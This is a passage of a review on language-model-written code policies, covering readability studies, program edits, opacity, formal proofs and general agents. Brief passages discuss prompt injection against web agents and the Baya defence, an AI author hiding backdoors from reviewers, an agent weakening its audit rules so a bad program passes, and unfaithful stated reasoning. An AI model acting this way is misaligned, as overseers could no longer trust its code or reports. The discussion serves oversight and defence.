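Simpler policies didn't always have lower returns. On the lunar-landing task, return stayed high as the policies got simpler, up to a point, and a small network gave the best compromise between simplicity and return. On Pong, a tree gave the best compromise, and only fairly simple policies solved the game. On Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 numbers in each observation, none of the policies reached the target score.

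In other work, making policies readable also hurt performance on some tasks. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) introduced INTERPRETER, which turns trained networks into Python decision trees. Its programs matched the networks on two simulated robots but couldn't control two others, Walker2d and Hopper. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained trees that blend all their branches, then converted them into ordinary trees that follow one branch at a time. The conversion lowered the return only from 500 to 499.5 on cart-pole, but from 98 to −88 on lunar landing.

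Time and size measure how much work a reader has to do, not whether the program makes sense. Swapping the names of two variables would change neither measure. INTERPRETER copied an expert's rule for fertilizing maize, which is to apply 27, 35 and 54 units of fertilizer at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The resulting program is small and quick and gives exactly the same doses. But few readers would recover the simple schedule from it, because it contains tests such as `nitrogen - days_planting < -39.50`, where a number of days is subtracted from an amount of nitrogen.

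The measures also can't yet handle loops whose length depends on the situation, which language models use freely in Python. The results broadly agree with earlier user studies, but Kohler and colleagues didn't test people on these policies.

Bashir and colleagues tried to measure meaning more directly. GPT-4 explained a program in everyday language, a second copy of GPT-4 tried to rebuild the program from that explanation, and a script compared how the two programs behaved. They tested 20 programs for the strategy game MicroRTS, written in a small domain-specific language. The best of five rebuilt programs chose the same action as the original about 94% of the time. When they added 23 useless lines to each program, this fell to 73%, no better than picking another program from the same set at random.

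This suggests that unused code, like the curb detector, makes an explanation worse. But GPT-4 may know more about strategy games than the person reading the program, and Bashir and colleagues still regard user studies as the gold standard.

### Asking people to use what they read

The best test of whether people can predict a policy's actions is an online experiment by Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*. They recruited 231 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person watched short clips of a simulated car on a highway and chose what it would do next from five options. They made four predictions without help and four with an explanation of the car's policy. The explanation was a decision-tree diagram, the same logic written as an if-else program,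 a text description, or a simplified text.

People with the tree got about one more of the four questions right than people with either text. The program also beat the simplified text on a score that accounted for confidence and for the earlier predictions. But people found the program the hardest to use, and they rated the simplified text more useful than the tree or the program. If the students in the MLES check were like these participants, their opinion of the code is a poor guide to how well they could predict its actions.

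Experience also mattered. People with little background in computer science predicted better from the simplified text than from the tree or the program, and one participant called the program "functionally useless". *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* (Srivastava, Colas and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which rules written in ordinary language improved people's performance when they did the task themselves. But such rules may leave out parts of the policy, so they are less useful for checking it.

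Two smaller studies are less informative. In the 2019 decision-tree study, 15 people traced cart-pole policies by hand for five observations each. They were faster with a tree or a list of rules than with a simplified neural network, and rated both more highly, but the reported results don't include the number of correct predictions. For INTERPRETER, 19 machine-learning practitioners rated four Pong policies from 0 to 10. They gave the Python program the highest ratings for how well they could follow it and how much they trusted it. But they were told they didn't have to read the policies carefully, so the ratings reflect first impressions.

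Finding bugs is closer to what an engineer would have to do. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested how well 35 students, academics and professional developers found bugs in ordinary Java code. Each participant wrote one short method alone and another with help from a language model, then looked for planted bugs in both and in a third method they had never seen.

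| Code | Faults found | Estimated time per fault |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 32.5 s |
| Written with a language model | 80.0% | 41.6 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 s |

A program from an evolutionary search is new to everyone who reads it, so the last row is probably the best guide. Readers missed a third of the faults even though each method was short, came with a description of what it should do, and definitely contained faults. Faults in a controller could well be harder to find, because a badly tuned constant doesn't contradict the description the way an inverted condition does.

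Self-ratings were somewhat informative in this experiment, since people who gave higher ratings tended to find faults faster. But the ratings were too coarse to show the whole difference, since 18 of the 33 people gave the same rating to the code they had written alone and the code they had written with help.

People may understand their code less well when they use a coding agent. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website, and those who used a coding agent did substantially worse on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot. Automated quality checks can miss this problem. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) found that model-written code had fewer bugs and often took less effort to fix, but it used software metrics and didn't test how well people understood the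 code.

### Karel, Python and a planner

How much a reader can predict about a program's behavior without running it depends heavily on what the program is allowed to do. The table compares the one-line Karel program that picks up a marker and moves on, the Car Racing program, and Weng's Ant program, which controls a four-legged robot and tries 48 short plans before every step.

| | Karel program | Car Racing program | Ant planner |
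|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | Obvious once the reader knows whether there is a marker underfoot | A short calculation, once something has located the road in the image | Requires simulating 384 steps of physics |
| Whole episode | Easy | Depends on how the car handles | Out of reach by hand |
| A fact that holds in every case | It never puts a marker down | It never brakes harder than 0.1 while it can see the road ahead | It applies the start of the best plan it tried |

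Karel programs are easy to check because the language is small. The robot can test four yes-or-no facts about its surroundings, which makes $2^4 = 16$ combinations at any point in a program, few enough for a person to go through them all. Only the commands for picking up and putting down markers change the map, so a reader doesn't have to look for other changes.

The Car Racing program receives a 96 × 96 × 3 image, or 27,648 numbers, and can call any function in a large image-processing library. One line detects curbs by searching for hues of 180 and above. The library's hues stop at 179 for this type of image, so the detector, which the program doesn't use, could never find a curb. Another line counts anything as road if its brightest color channel is between 60 and 200. The grass has a value of about 204, so the program would count slightly darker grass as road. A reader has to know both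 the library and the game's colors to see either problem.

This freedom also makes the program possible. No Karel program could steer from an image, and none could plan ahead as the Ant program does. An engineer can make a Python program somewhat easier to check by limiting it to a short list of approved functions.

Even when the language is small, a reader may need to know a lot about the environment to predict what a program will do. Bashir and colleagues print a ten-line MicroRTS program that gives top priority to training workers by putting that command in an inner loop. GPT-4's rebuilt version puts the command in the outer loop, which seems to let other purchases come first. But the two programs behave identically in their tests. While the player is training workers, it has no barracks for training soldiers and can't afford to build one, so it has nothing else to spend the money on.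 A reader who knew the language but not the prices would probably expect the programs to behave differently.

### Adding a speed limit

Suppose an engineer wants to keep the Car Racing program below a speed of 40 in the game's units. The obvious edit is

```
if car_speed > 40:
    throttle = 0
```

The engineer has to put these lines just before the program returns its action. If they go near the top, where the program first sets the throttle to zero, later lines overwrite the value they set.

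At a speed of 45 on a straight, the edit cuts the throttle from 0.05 to 0, which changes very little. In a bend with a steering value of 0.7, it cuts the throttle from 0.3 to 0 and leaves the brake at 0.1. The limit therefore mainly affects bends, but an engineer who believed the comments would expect it to mainly affect straights.

The car can also coast above 40 for a while, since nothing in the edit makes it brake. If the engineer adds braking, the car may skid when it brakes and steers hard at the same time. The old and new programs should drive the same set of tracks, including some that nobody used during development, and the engineer should compare:

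- the highest speed, and how long the car stays above 40
- how often it leaves the road, especially in bends
- how much of the track it completes, since a slower car may run out of time
- whether the throttle flickers on and off as the speed crosses 40

Reading the code shows that the two programs choose the same action for the same inputs whenever the speed is 40 or less, because the new lines have no effect at those speeds. The car may still take a different path, since one change in speed alters all its later inputs.

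This edit is weak evidence that code policies are easier to change than neural ones. The same lines would work just as well on a neural network's output, and adding them wouldn't require understanding the network.

One of INTERPRETER's best-known edits has the same weakness. Seaquest gives no reward for bringing rescued divers to the surface, so the policy seldom did it. Kohler and colleagues added a line at the top of the program that sends the submarine up whenever it has a diver, and the share of cases in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. But an engineer could put the same line in front of a neural policy. The line also runs before all the others, so it overrides any rule for dodging or shooting enemies, and a tester should check how often the submarine now gets hit on the way up.

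The Pong edit is better evidence for code. One of the program's six tests used the vertical position of the opponent's paddle, which normally follows the ball closely, so the program did badly in a version of the game where the opponent stands still after hitting the ball. Kohler and colleagues replaced `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y` in that test. The program then played well in both versions without retraining, whereas an earlier method had to hide the opponent and retrain the network. They had built the system and already knew about the fault, so it remains unclear how often a newcomer would find the right line to change.

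## Whether a program inherits the opacity of the model that wrote it

Kohler and colleagues replaced `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y` in their Pong program without needing to know how the original network had come to rely on the opponent's paddle. Programs written by a language model raise the same issue on a larger scale, because nobody can fully explain how a model such as GPT-6 Astra arrives at a line of code. One view is that this makes its programs opaque too, however clear they look. The opposing view is that a finished program doesn't inherit the model's opacity.

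### Opaque to whom, and about what

The usual definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know every element of the process that is relevant to judging the result. The process is essentially opaque if human limits make it impossible for the person to know all of these elements.

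A code policy involves two processes: a language model turns a prompt into a program, and the program turns observations into actions. The first is currently opaque to everyone, but the second may be opaque only until someone reads the program, which takes a minute for the one-line cart-pole rule. The two sides disagree about whether the process of writing a program is relevant to judging its actions. Humphreys's definition doesn't settle this, since it allows relevance to depend on the kind of process and on the reader, who may need a step in a proof that another reader finds trivial.

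An algorithm can also be opaque to only some of its users, as *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) points out, and San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees. A lander's program might be clear to the engineer who studied it and opaque to the operator who has to switch it off.

A program can also be opaque in its own right. Humphreys stresses that code in a file becomes a simulation only when it runs, and that most runs have far too many steps for anyone to follow. Weng's program for the four-legged robot is hard to predict for this reason, since it simulates 384 steps of physics before each real one, and it would be just as hard to predict if a person had written it.

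In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton distinguished three meanings of "transparent": a person can simulate the whole model, each part of it has a meaning, or people understand the algorithm that produced it. A code policy written by a language model can be transparent in the first two senses but not the third.

### The same text from two authors

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) recalls that he and Dennis Ritchie, his collaborator on Unix, once accidentally wrote the same 20-line program, identical character for character. Suppose a language model had written Ritchie's copy. Both copies would still do the same thing on every input and take the same time to understand, and the same proofs would hold for both. It would make little sense to call one of them opaque because a model wrote it.

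The main argument against inheritance is that once nobody is changing a program, its behavior depends only on its text, its inputs and the system it runs on. Deleting the language model wouldn't change the program's actions. In a neural policy, by contrast, the weights that people can't interpret choose the actions. Lin and colleagues draw the same contrast when they propose replacing opaque parameters, which other agents can't interpret, with source code.

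Human authors are opaque too. Many of our brain processes are inaccessible to us, as a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) notes. Engineers still use a formula without knowing how its inventor's brain came up with it.

Some people do react to where code comes from, though. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) had 111 master's students and 14 professionals choose between two patches for each of four security flaws. After each choice, they told the participant that a person had written one patch and a language model the other, although GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written all of them. Most participants ignored the labels, but those who switched tended to move to the patch labeled "human", and some admitted to the bias.

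The patches hadn't changed, so someone who fully understood both had no reason to switch. But most reviewers don't understand everything they approve, and for them the author's identity can be reasonable evidence about faults they may have missed. The argument that a program doesn't inherit its model's opacity is therefore strongest for code that someone has thoroughly checked.

### Why 0.4?

The best steel-rolling program from Siboni and colleagues decides how hard to squeeze a slab from the size of the metal's grains. Simplified, the rule is:

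```
if grain_size > 2 * target_grain:
    strain = 0.8
elif grain_size > target_grain:
    strain = 0.4
else:
    strain = 0.1
reduction = thickness * (1 - exp(-strain))
```

Suppose the slab is 60 mm thick, needs several more passes, and has grains slightly larger than the target. The program uses a strain of 0.4 and requests a reduction of $60 \times (1 - e^{-0.4}) = 19.8$ mm. If the grains were already small enough, it would request 5.7 mm.

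Anyone can do this calculation, but nothing in the text explains why the number is 0.4. It may come from metallurgy, from trial and error on the eight jobs used in the search, or from a guess that happened to work. An engineer rolling a different steel would need to know which, because a metallurgical constant might have a published value for the new steel, while a number fitted to the eight jobs would need refitting.

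There is a strong argument that a program inherits the opacity of the model that wrote it. People rely on the reasons behind code as well as its text, and here those reasons may exist only inside the model. *Future of Code with Generative AI* (2025) treats an account of the reasoning behind generated code as the most advanced form of transparency. An engineer could ask the model why it chose a value such as 0.4, but the model would generate a new answer that might have little to do with how it originally produced the number.

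Someone who asks "why 0.4?" may want to know what led the model to write that number. Part of the explanation may be recorded, since Siboni and colleagues put metallurgical knowledge in the prompt and had the model describe its strategy before coding. The rest is in the model's weights.

The other is the justification, meaning what would go wrong with a different number. This depends on the steel and the mill, so the engineer can investigate it without the author by trying 0.3 and 0.5 on all 81 test jobs in the simulator. For most maintenance work, the justification is what matters, but it is harder to get without a good simulator because each trial might ruin a real slab.

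If a program's faults are accidental, carefully reading a random tenth of the code gives some idea of how many faults the rest contains. If the author might be hiding a fault, a clean sample is much less reassuring, because the author would put the fault where reviewers were least likely to look. *Future of Code with Generative AI* acknowledges that people have hidden backdoors in software too, but argues that the scale and complexity of generated code make the problem worse.

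### Explanations from the same source

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, not black boxes with explanations attached. A separate explanation can't be completely faithful to a black box, because it could then replace the black box. The code in a code policy is the policy itself, so it meets Rudin's demand to the extent that people can follow it. The comments and the language model's stated rationale are separate explanations and can be wrong.

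The comments in the cart-pole and car-racing programs described earlier were wrong about what the code did. The steel program has a subtler fault, a cautious branch that never runs. The branch, commented "CONSERVATIVE: split into two passes", is meant for the end of a job and sets the reduction to half of what remains. With 20 mm to go and a limit of 30 mm per pass, it would take 10 mm. But in every such case an earlier line has already ended the function by removing all that remains in one pass, here the full 20 mm. A reader who trusted the comment would therefore expect a smaller reduction than the program makes.

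A false comment can also mislead another language model. In one example from *CodeCrash* (2025), a short function collects the items from three lists into a dictionary, but its comments falsely describe the result as always empty. GPT-4o traced the code correctly step by step, then gave an answer that matched the comments, without mentioning them in its written reasoning. This is one case with an older model, but it shows that a model's stated reasoning can omit what determined its answer.

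A model that writes both a policy and its tests can make the same mistake in both. If it wrongly treats a positive number as "down" in some game, it may write a policy that moves the wrong way and a test that checks for that wrong movement, so the policy will pass.

A second model helps as a reviewer only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 30% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, 9% get past both. If they miss the same faults, 30% still get through. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents will replace human inspection, but concedes that an author and reviewer from the same model family may have related blind spots. It recommends specialized models for security checks.

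Some blind spots come from missing information, which a different model may also lack. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of several short Python functions. Claude caught five textbook bugs, such as a leap-year rule that mishandled centuries, in every run. When the bugs broke rules specific to a particular field, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the function. For a function that interpolates rates, Claude objected in all five reviews that the code assumed sorted data, but it missed the wrong interpolation method and declared the code correct. Nothing in the code stated which method the user needed, which explains the miss. Four models from three families showed the same range of detection rates, though each experiment used only five functions, so the rates can't be generalized.

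A reviewer can also reject faulty code for the wrong reason, so *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) separately checks whether a model's explanation matches the known bug and its symptoms. The same check would suit policies, since a reviewer could reject a lander program for its variable names and miss the sign error that makes the lander crash.

All of this gives much more reason to distrust the model's explanation of its code than to distrust the code itself. Anyone can compare a comment with the line below it, or delete every comment and confirm that the program still behaves the same. We have no equally direct way to check a network's explanation of its own action against its weights.

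### Reviewed code and reviewable code

A readable program can go years without anyone inspecting it properly. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which 47 developers worked on five programming tasks. Those who used an early OpenAI coding model wrote less secure code on four of the tasks, yet rated their solutions as more secure. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) adds that 36% of the assisted participants wrote code vulnerable to a common database attack, compared with 7% of the others. But a similar study with 58 participants found only marginal differences on one task in the C language.

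Models have improved a lot since then, and a newer one would probably avoid many of those flaws. But better models may make the reviewers' overconfidence worse by giving people fewer reasons to look closely. People are also less likely to read long code. *Beyond Passing Tests* lists a comparison with open-source Python projects in which coding agents' code was 2.3 times more verbose.

Anyone who claims that a policy is transparent because it is code therefore also needs to say who has read it. In Humphreys's terms, an unread program is still opaque to everyone who relies on it. Unlike a large network, though, the program may take only an afternoon to understand.

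### Faults that no reader of the source can see

Thompson's lecture is best known for an attack that even a perfect reader of the source code would not detect. The attack targets a compiler, which translates source code into the instructions that a machine runs.

Thompson first changed the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password that Thompson knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would soon notice this, so Thompson also made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. After compiling this version once, Thompson could delete both changes from the source. The source of both programs was then clean, but every new copy of the compiler still produced a login program with the secret password.

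Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people from code they don't trust, and suggested that trusting the programmers may matter more. In his attack, though, the compiler introduced the fault and would have corrupted a login program by any author, so the attack isn't evidence that a program inherits its author's opacity. Readers also have to trust the tools that run a program, but that is equally true of human-written policies.

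A language model's opacity becomes a concern when the model writes the tools as well as the policy. If a coding agent builds the simulator, the tests and the policy, any of the three could contain a fault, and an engineer who reads only the policy has checked only one of them.

### Proof in place of trust

A machine-checked proof lets people accept code without trusting its author or reading all of it. A small program called a proof checker examines each step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have a model prove its code correct than have people review it, because if the model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

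Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a complete proof of the theorem in 11 days, in the language of the Lean proof checker. The proof contains 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take 150 days, but nobody has to read it all because Lean checked it. People mainly need to confirm that the final statement correctly says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2.

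Statements to be proved about software are rarely short and familiar. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). The work also uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs that call the libraries. They guarantee that each program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, but only on inputs under 64 MB and in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

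These proofs cover the compiled machine code, so they partly answer Thompson. A corrupted compiler couldn't introduce a crash without invalidating the proof. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, counts this as a real gain, but notes that people must still trust the proof checker and the models of the processor and operating system. Keles wants people to name the verified properties instead of calling software "formally verified".

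Thompson's corrupted login program could pass a proof that it never crashes, because accepting a secret password isn't a crash. Likewise, a lunar-lander policy whose code is proven never to crash could still crash the lander. Siboni and colleagues' best controller stalled even though it obeyed all three proven safety rules.

No proof method works for every program, and even a provable program may contain code that the tools can't analyze. For one of the steel rules, on how rolling speed should respond to force, the automated prover Z3 reached a result for only 47 of the 174 programs, with 45 proofs and 2 counterexamples. The other 127 had to be checked with ordinary tests.

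Once a program is proved to satisfy a property, people need to judge the property rather than the program. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that writing the right specification has become the bottleneck now that models do much of the proving. Their company sells verification services, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but an independent experiment suggests that people find properties hard to judge.

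Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, gave 86 Python programmers short functions with assertions about their results. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated property is false. One function returns the elements that two lists share, without duplicates, so the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] should give [1]. The faulty assertion for this function compared the result with the shared elements from the first list without removing duplicates. In this example, it compared [1] with [1, 1] and rejected the right answer. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed the fault, while 92% of those who saw a correct assertion for the same function recognized it as correct.

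Across all the functions, participants recognized 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the faulty ones, and they were equally confident about both. More experienced programmers did no better. Comments explaining the assertions didn't help overall. With incomplete comments, participants were more confident than with no comments and less accurate than with exact ones.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assertions, and a current model would make fewer mistakes, but human errors would still limit how much review could help. If only 10% of a model's proposed properties were wrong, reviewers like these would accept 51% of the wrong ones and 74% of the right ones. About 7% of the accepted properties would then still be wrong, even if their proofs were flawless.

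A property is usually much shorter than the program it describes, and people can write it themselves before the model writes any code. An engineer who writes "never roll the slab thinner than the target" knows why the rule is there, even if nobody knows why the program uses the number 0.4.

### A program that keeps changing

The case against inheritance depends on the program's text staying the same, but many code policies change constantly while a model works on them. Humphreys defines opacity relative to a person at a particular time, so a program can become opaque to an engineer who understood an earlier version. In the run that produced the best steel program, the programs began to define their own helper functions at iteration 7, and the one at iteration 15 stored information between calls in a global variable. An engineer who had studied the fifth version would have had to work out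 parts of these later programs from scratch.

Siboni and colleagues acknowledge that manual inspection can't keep up with a search that produces dozens of candidates. If a version takes an engineer two hours to understand and an agent produces ten a day, the engineer falls behind on the first day. From then on, people depend on the model to change the program and to explain the changes, even though each version would run without the model.

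One solution is for the engineer to freeze one version of the program, study it and run only that version. The argument from identical texts then applies again. This suits a controller for a stable process better than a program that has to keep adapting to new opponents.

The engineer can keep the required properties fixed instead of trying to understand every version of the program. The steel audit is fast enough to check each revision before the mill uses it. This works only if the agent can't edit the properties or the audit, since it could otherwise get a bad program accepted by weakening a rule. The engineer would then know some things that each version will never do, but might not know how it chooses its actions.

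## Whether code policies can scale to general autonomous agents

Freezing one version of a program and studying it is practical for a steel mill. The larger hope is to do the same for an agent that does tasks on the web or housework. A language model would write the agent's program ahead of time, people would test it, and it would then run without a large network choosing each action.

A general agent controlled by a code policy would be fast and cheap to run. The humanoid programs in *HuGo* issue commands far faster than a large language model could. In the text games that Lou and colleagues used, having GPT-5.2 choose every move cost about $2.67 per play, while the code policies cost almost nothing to run. A fixed program takes the same actions whenever it gets the same inputs and random seed, so an engineer can replay a failure exactly. People can also examine the program before it acts.

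A code policy would also be harder to hijack. Web agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text on a page, such as a product review, contains instructions for the agent. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Baya, a system in which a model writes a Python program for the user's request before seeing any live page. The program treats page text only as data, so the text can't add new operations. None of 84 test attacks influenced Baya's actions with any of the three models tested. Agents that had access to the same website functions but chose each step as they went were influenced by an average of 16.2% of the attacks, although the attackers rarely achieved their full goal.

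However, each of these programs does only one job. Lou and colleagues generate a separate program for every game, and Baya writes one for every request. A general agent would need either one enormous program or a model that keeps writing small ones. In the second case, the model would still be part of the agent, and people would have to review its programs as fast as it writes them.

### Images and open-ended language

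In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng can't imagine a coding agent solving ImageNet in pure Python without a neural network. In ImageNet, a program has to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Codex could find the ball in Breakout by its color because the game always draws it the same way, but a rule for recognizing a spaniel would have to work for any pose, lighting and background.

This limit applies only to readable programs. A coding agent could instead write code that trains a network, but people couldn't read how that network recognizes a spaniel. Garnier and colleagues banned networks from their flow controllers for this reason.

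Weng proposes that robots use small networks to recognize objects and estimate their positions; code to handle rules, safety limits and recovery from minor faults; and a language model to update the code after failures. The code would have layers for joints, limbs, balance and whole tasks. This is only a proposal, but the hybrid robot programs described earlier already combine networks and code in a similar way.

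Language poses a similar problem. Lou and colleagues left out nine games whose moves are free-form text or dialogue, such as Mafia, where players have to persuade and deceive one another. Even a simple request can require interpretation. Chow and colleagues give the example of finding reviewers who complain that a pair of headphones has ear cups that are too small. A search for "small" would miss "they squash my ears" and would match "a small price to pay". They cite an earlier analysis, which estimated that 19% of the tasks in WebArena, a standard set of web tasks, need a model to interpret text and that ordinary code can handle the rest.

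### How much code an agent can maintain

Even where rules work, a general agent would need a great many of them. Weng uses the term "coupling complexity" for the number of interdependent states, rules, tests, feedback signals and past constraints that an update has to take into account. This differs from length, since an 80-line program in which every line affects every other may be much harder to maintain than a 500-line program with clear divisions and good tests.

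Suppose a program has 100 rules and any two of them might interact. An update could then disturb any of $100 \times 99/2 = 4{,}950$ pairs. If an engineer divides the rules into ten modules of ten that affect one another only through fixed interfaces, there are 45 pairs of rules inside each module and 45 pairs of modules, or $10 \times 45 + 45 = 495$ possible interactions, a tenth as many.

Weng expects stronger models with longer memories to handle more coupling, and tests and replays to reduce how much a model has to keep track of. An agent that only adds patches will eventually exceed its capacity, so it also has to merge old patches into simpler rules. These are working hypotheses, and Weng doesn't offer a way to measure coupling complexity.

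*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives some idea of how much coding agents can do. It describes converting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, to the programming language Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, and the new version has about 780,000. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, supervised by one engineer, and the project took 11 days and cost about $165,000. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

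For the rewrite, Sumner wanted to split the program into about 100 modules, but many of them had circular dependencies. Removing these revealed about 16,000 compiler errors. Claude could work through the errors because the compiler listed each one, and an existing test suite with more than a million checks showed whether the program still behaved correctly. This fits Weng's hypothesis that tools and tests take over part of the work.

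The designer of a general agent wouldn't have this advantage. The old version of Bun already defined the right behavior in nearly every case, but no test suite covers everything that might happen in a kitchen. Bun is good evidence that coding agents can handle hundreds of thousands of lines when they have such a reference, but much weaker evidence that they could write an equally large policy without one.

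People would also struggle to read such a program. Assume that a careful reader gets through 200 lines an hour. The 59-line lunar-lander program would take about 18 minutes. The new version of Bun would take

$$\frac{780{,}000}{200} = 3{,}900 \text{ hours}$$

At 200 lines an hour and six hours a day, reading that code would take 650 working days, or nearly three years. At 1,000 lines an hour, it would still take 130 days. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, which would take six and a half hours to read at 200 lines an hour.

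An engineer might not need to read all of an agent's code. If all of a robot's commands pass through one 300-line module that limits force and speed, the engineer can check those limits by reading that module, which takes an hour and a half. But the engineer also has to confirm that no other code can bypass or change the module, and still won't know whether the robot will do its job well.

### Models that act directly

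The strongest competition comes from general models that stay in control throughout the task. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes AMP1, an Apple system from November 2026. A model looks at camera images, writes a short piece of Python that moves the robot's gripper, checks the result and writes the next piece. The system has no ready-made skills for grasping or placing objects.

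AMP1 with Gemini 4 Argon succeeded 85.6% of the time on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tabletop tasks, without practice or demonstrations. The best vision-language-action model scored 49.2%. AMP1 receives depth measurements, which most vision-language-action models don't, but they don't explain the gap. With Claude Opus 5.5 instead of Gemini, AMP1 still scored 75.8% using only ordinary color images, compared with 82.8% using all its sensors.

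AMP1's main advantage is that it can change its approach during a task. In one trial, a robot had to put a bowl on a plate, but the bowl was upside down on a bin and too wide to grip. AMP1 slid the plate against the bin and pushed the bowl off the bin onto the plate. In another trial, the arm hit something that none of the cameras could see. AMP1 inferred from where the arm stopped that there was probably another shelf above, and approached from a different angle. A fixed program could handle either case only if its author had anticipated the problem and written a branch for it. RHO's fixed program sometimes kept retrying grasps that no longer suited an object's position.

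The 49.2% score is a neural network's, so it doesn't show how AMP1 compares with code policies. On the seven tasks where RHO's program succeeded 70% of the time, AMP1 succeeded in all 700 trials, though it used a newer model. HarnessPAI, a program that a model refined through practice on the test tasks, scored 96.3%, much higher than RHO's program. On LIBERO-PRO's altered tasks, HarnessPAI scored 96.5% and AMP1 95.2%. HarnessPAI calls a vision-language-action model to move the robot, so it isn't fully readable. Still, its results suggest that a program written in advance loses little performance when a model can refine it through practice on the tasks it will do, but loses much more when the task is new.

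AMP1 is also slow. It succeeded in 104 of 108 trials on real robots, but successful trials took 280 seconds on average, and the robot was moving for only 69 of those seconds. The simulated tests pause while the model runs, so their scores don't reflect this delay. AMP1 can't change a movement once it starts, which could be a serious problem if an object slips. A fixed program can check the gripper many times a second.

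Swapping in a better model can greatly improve an agent like AMP1, which scored 35.2% on RoboLab-120 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 82.8% with Opus 5.5. A fixed program doesn't improve until someone rewrites it, but its test results also remain valid until then. Engineers would have to retest the agent after a model swap.

AMP1 records its code and reasoning, so people can study what it did after an episode, but they can't review the code in advance because AMP1 writes new routines each time. The exception is a version that can save notes and code between episodes. On 42 tasks for a two-armed robot, practice raised its success rate from 26.4% to 84.1%. After two rounds of practice, it had saved code for 39 of the tasks and needed half as many model calls. When it could save only code, including comments, it still reached 81.0%, so much of what it learned could be stored in files that people can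 read. But a model still chose when to use the saved code, and Bagherieh and colleagues didn't test the code on its own. They suggest using this kind of experience to write fast controllers that run on the robot.

### A program for routine cases and a model for exceptions

Such controllers could handle routine work and call a model when something unexpected happens. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues for a similar division, with loops, branches and error handling in code and only judgment and language left to the model. A model with a 99% chance of moving on correctly after each of 100 files would get through them all only $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$ of the time, whereas a written loop goes through all 100.

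Baya provides the best evidence for this design. Across 581 web tasks and three models, it succeeded 77.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% for step-by-step agents that could use the same website functions. Only 13 of 627 programs (2%) contained a call to a model, although 19% of tasks seemed to need one. This may be partly because 105 programs used approximate text matching instead. Eleven of the 13 programs used the call, and the other two included it as a backup they didn't need.

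Before a Baya program runs, people can see every website operation it might perform, but they can't see why the model it calls classified one review as a complaint and another not. The model has no tools and only returns an answer to the program, so a malicious review might cause Baya to buy the wrong headphones but couldn't make it send someone the user's private messages.

The design has limits. Chow and colleagues had to build an interface to each website by hand. Baya's lead over the better step-by-step agent ranged from 22.9 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Baya also can't handle a request such as "find the email from my boss and do whatever it says", because the steps depend on text that the model hasn't seen when it writes the program.

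A new Baya program costs $0.70 on average, while the step-by-step agent costs $0.34 per task. If running a saved program again costs almost nothing, Baya becomes cheaper overall the third time someone needs the same task done.

*LACUNA* (2026) is more flexible because it lets a model write code for a gap in the program while the program runs. A compiler checks that the new code returns the right type of value and uses only permitted operations. If the code keeps failing the check, the program can switch to a fallback. A reader can see in advance what the new code may access, but not what it will do. The type check also can't catch every error. If a robot should fetch 4 cups and the code returns 40, the code still passes because both numbers are integers.

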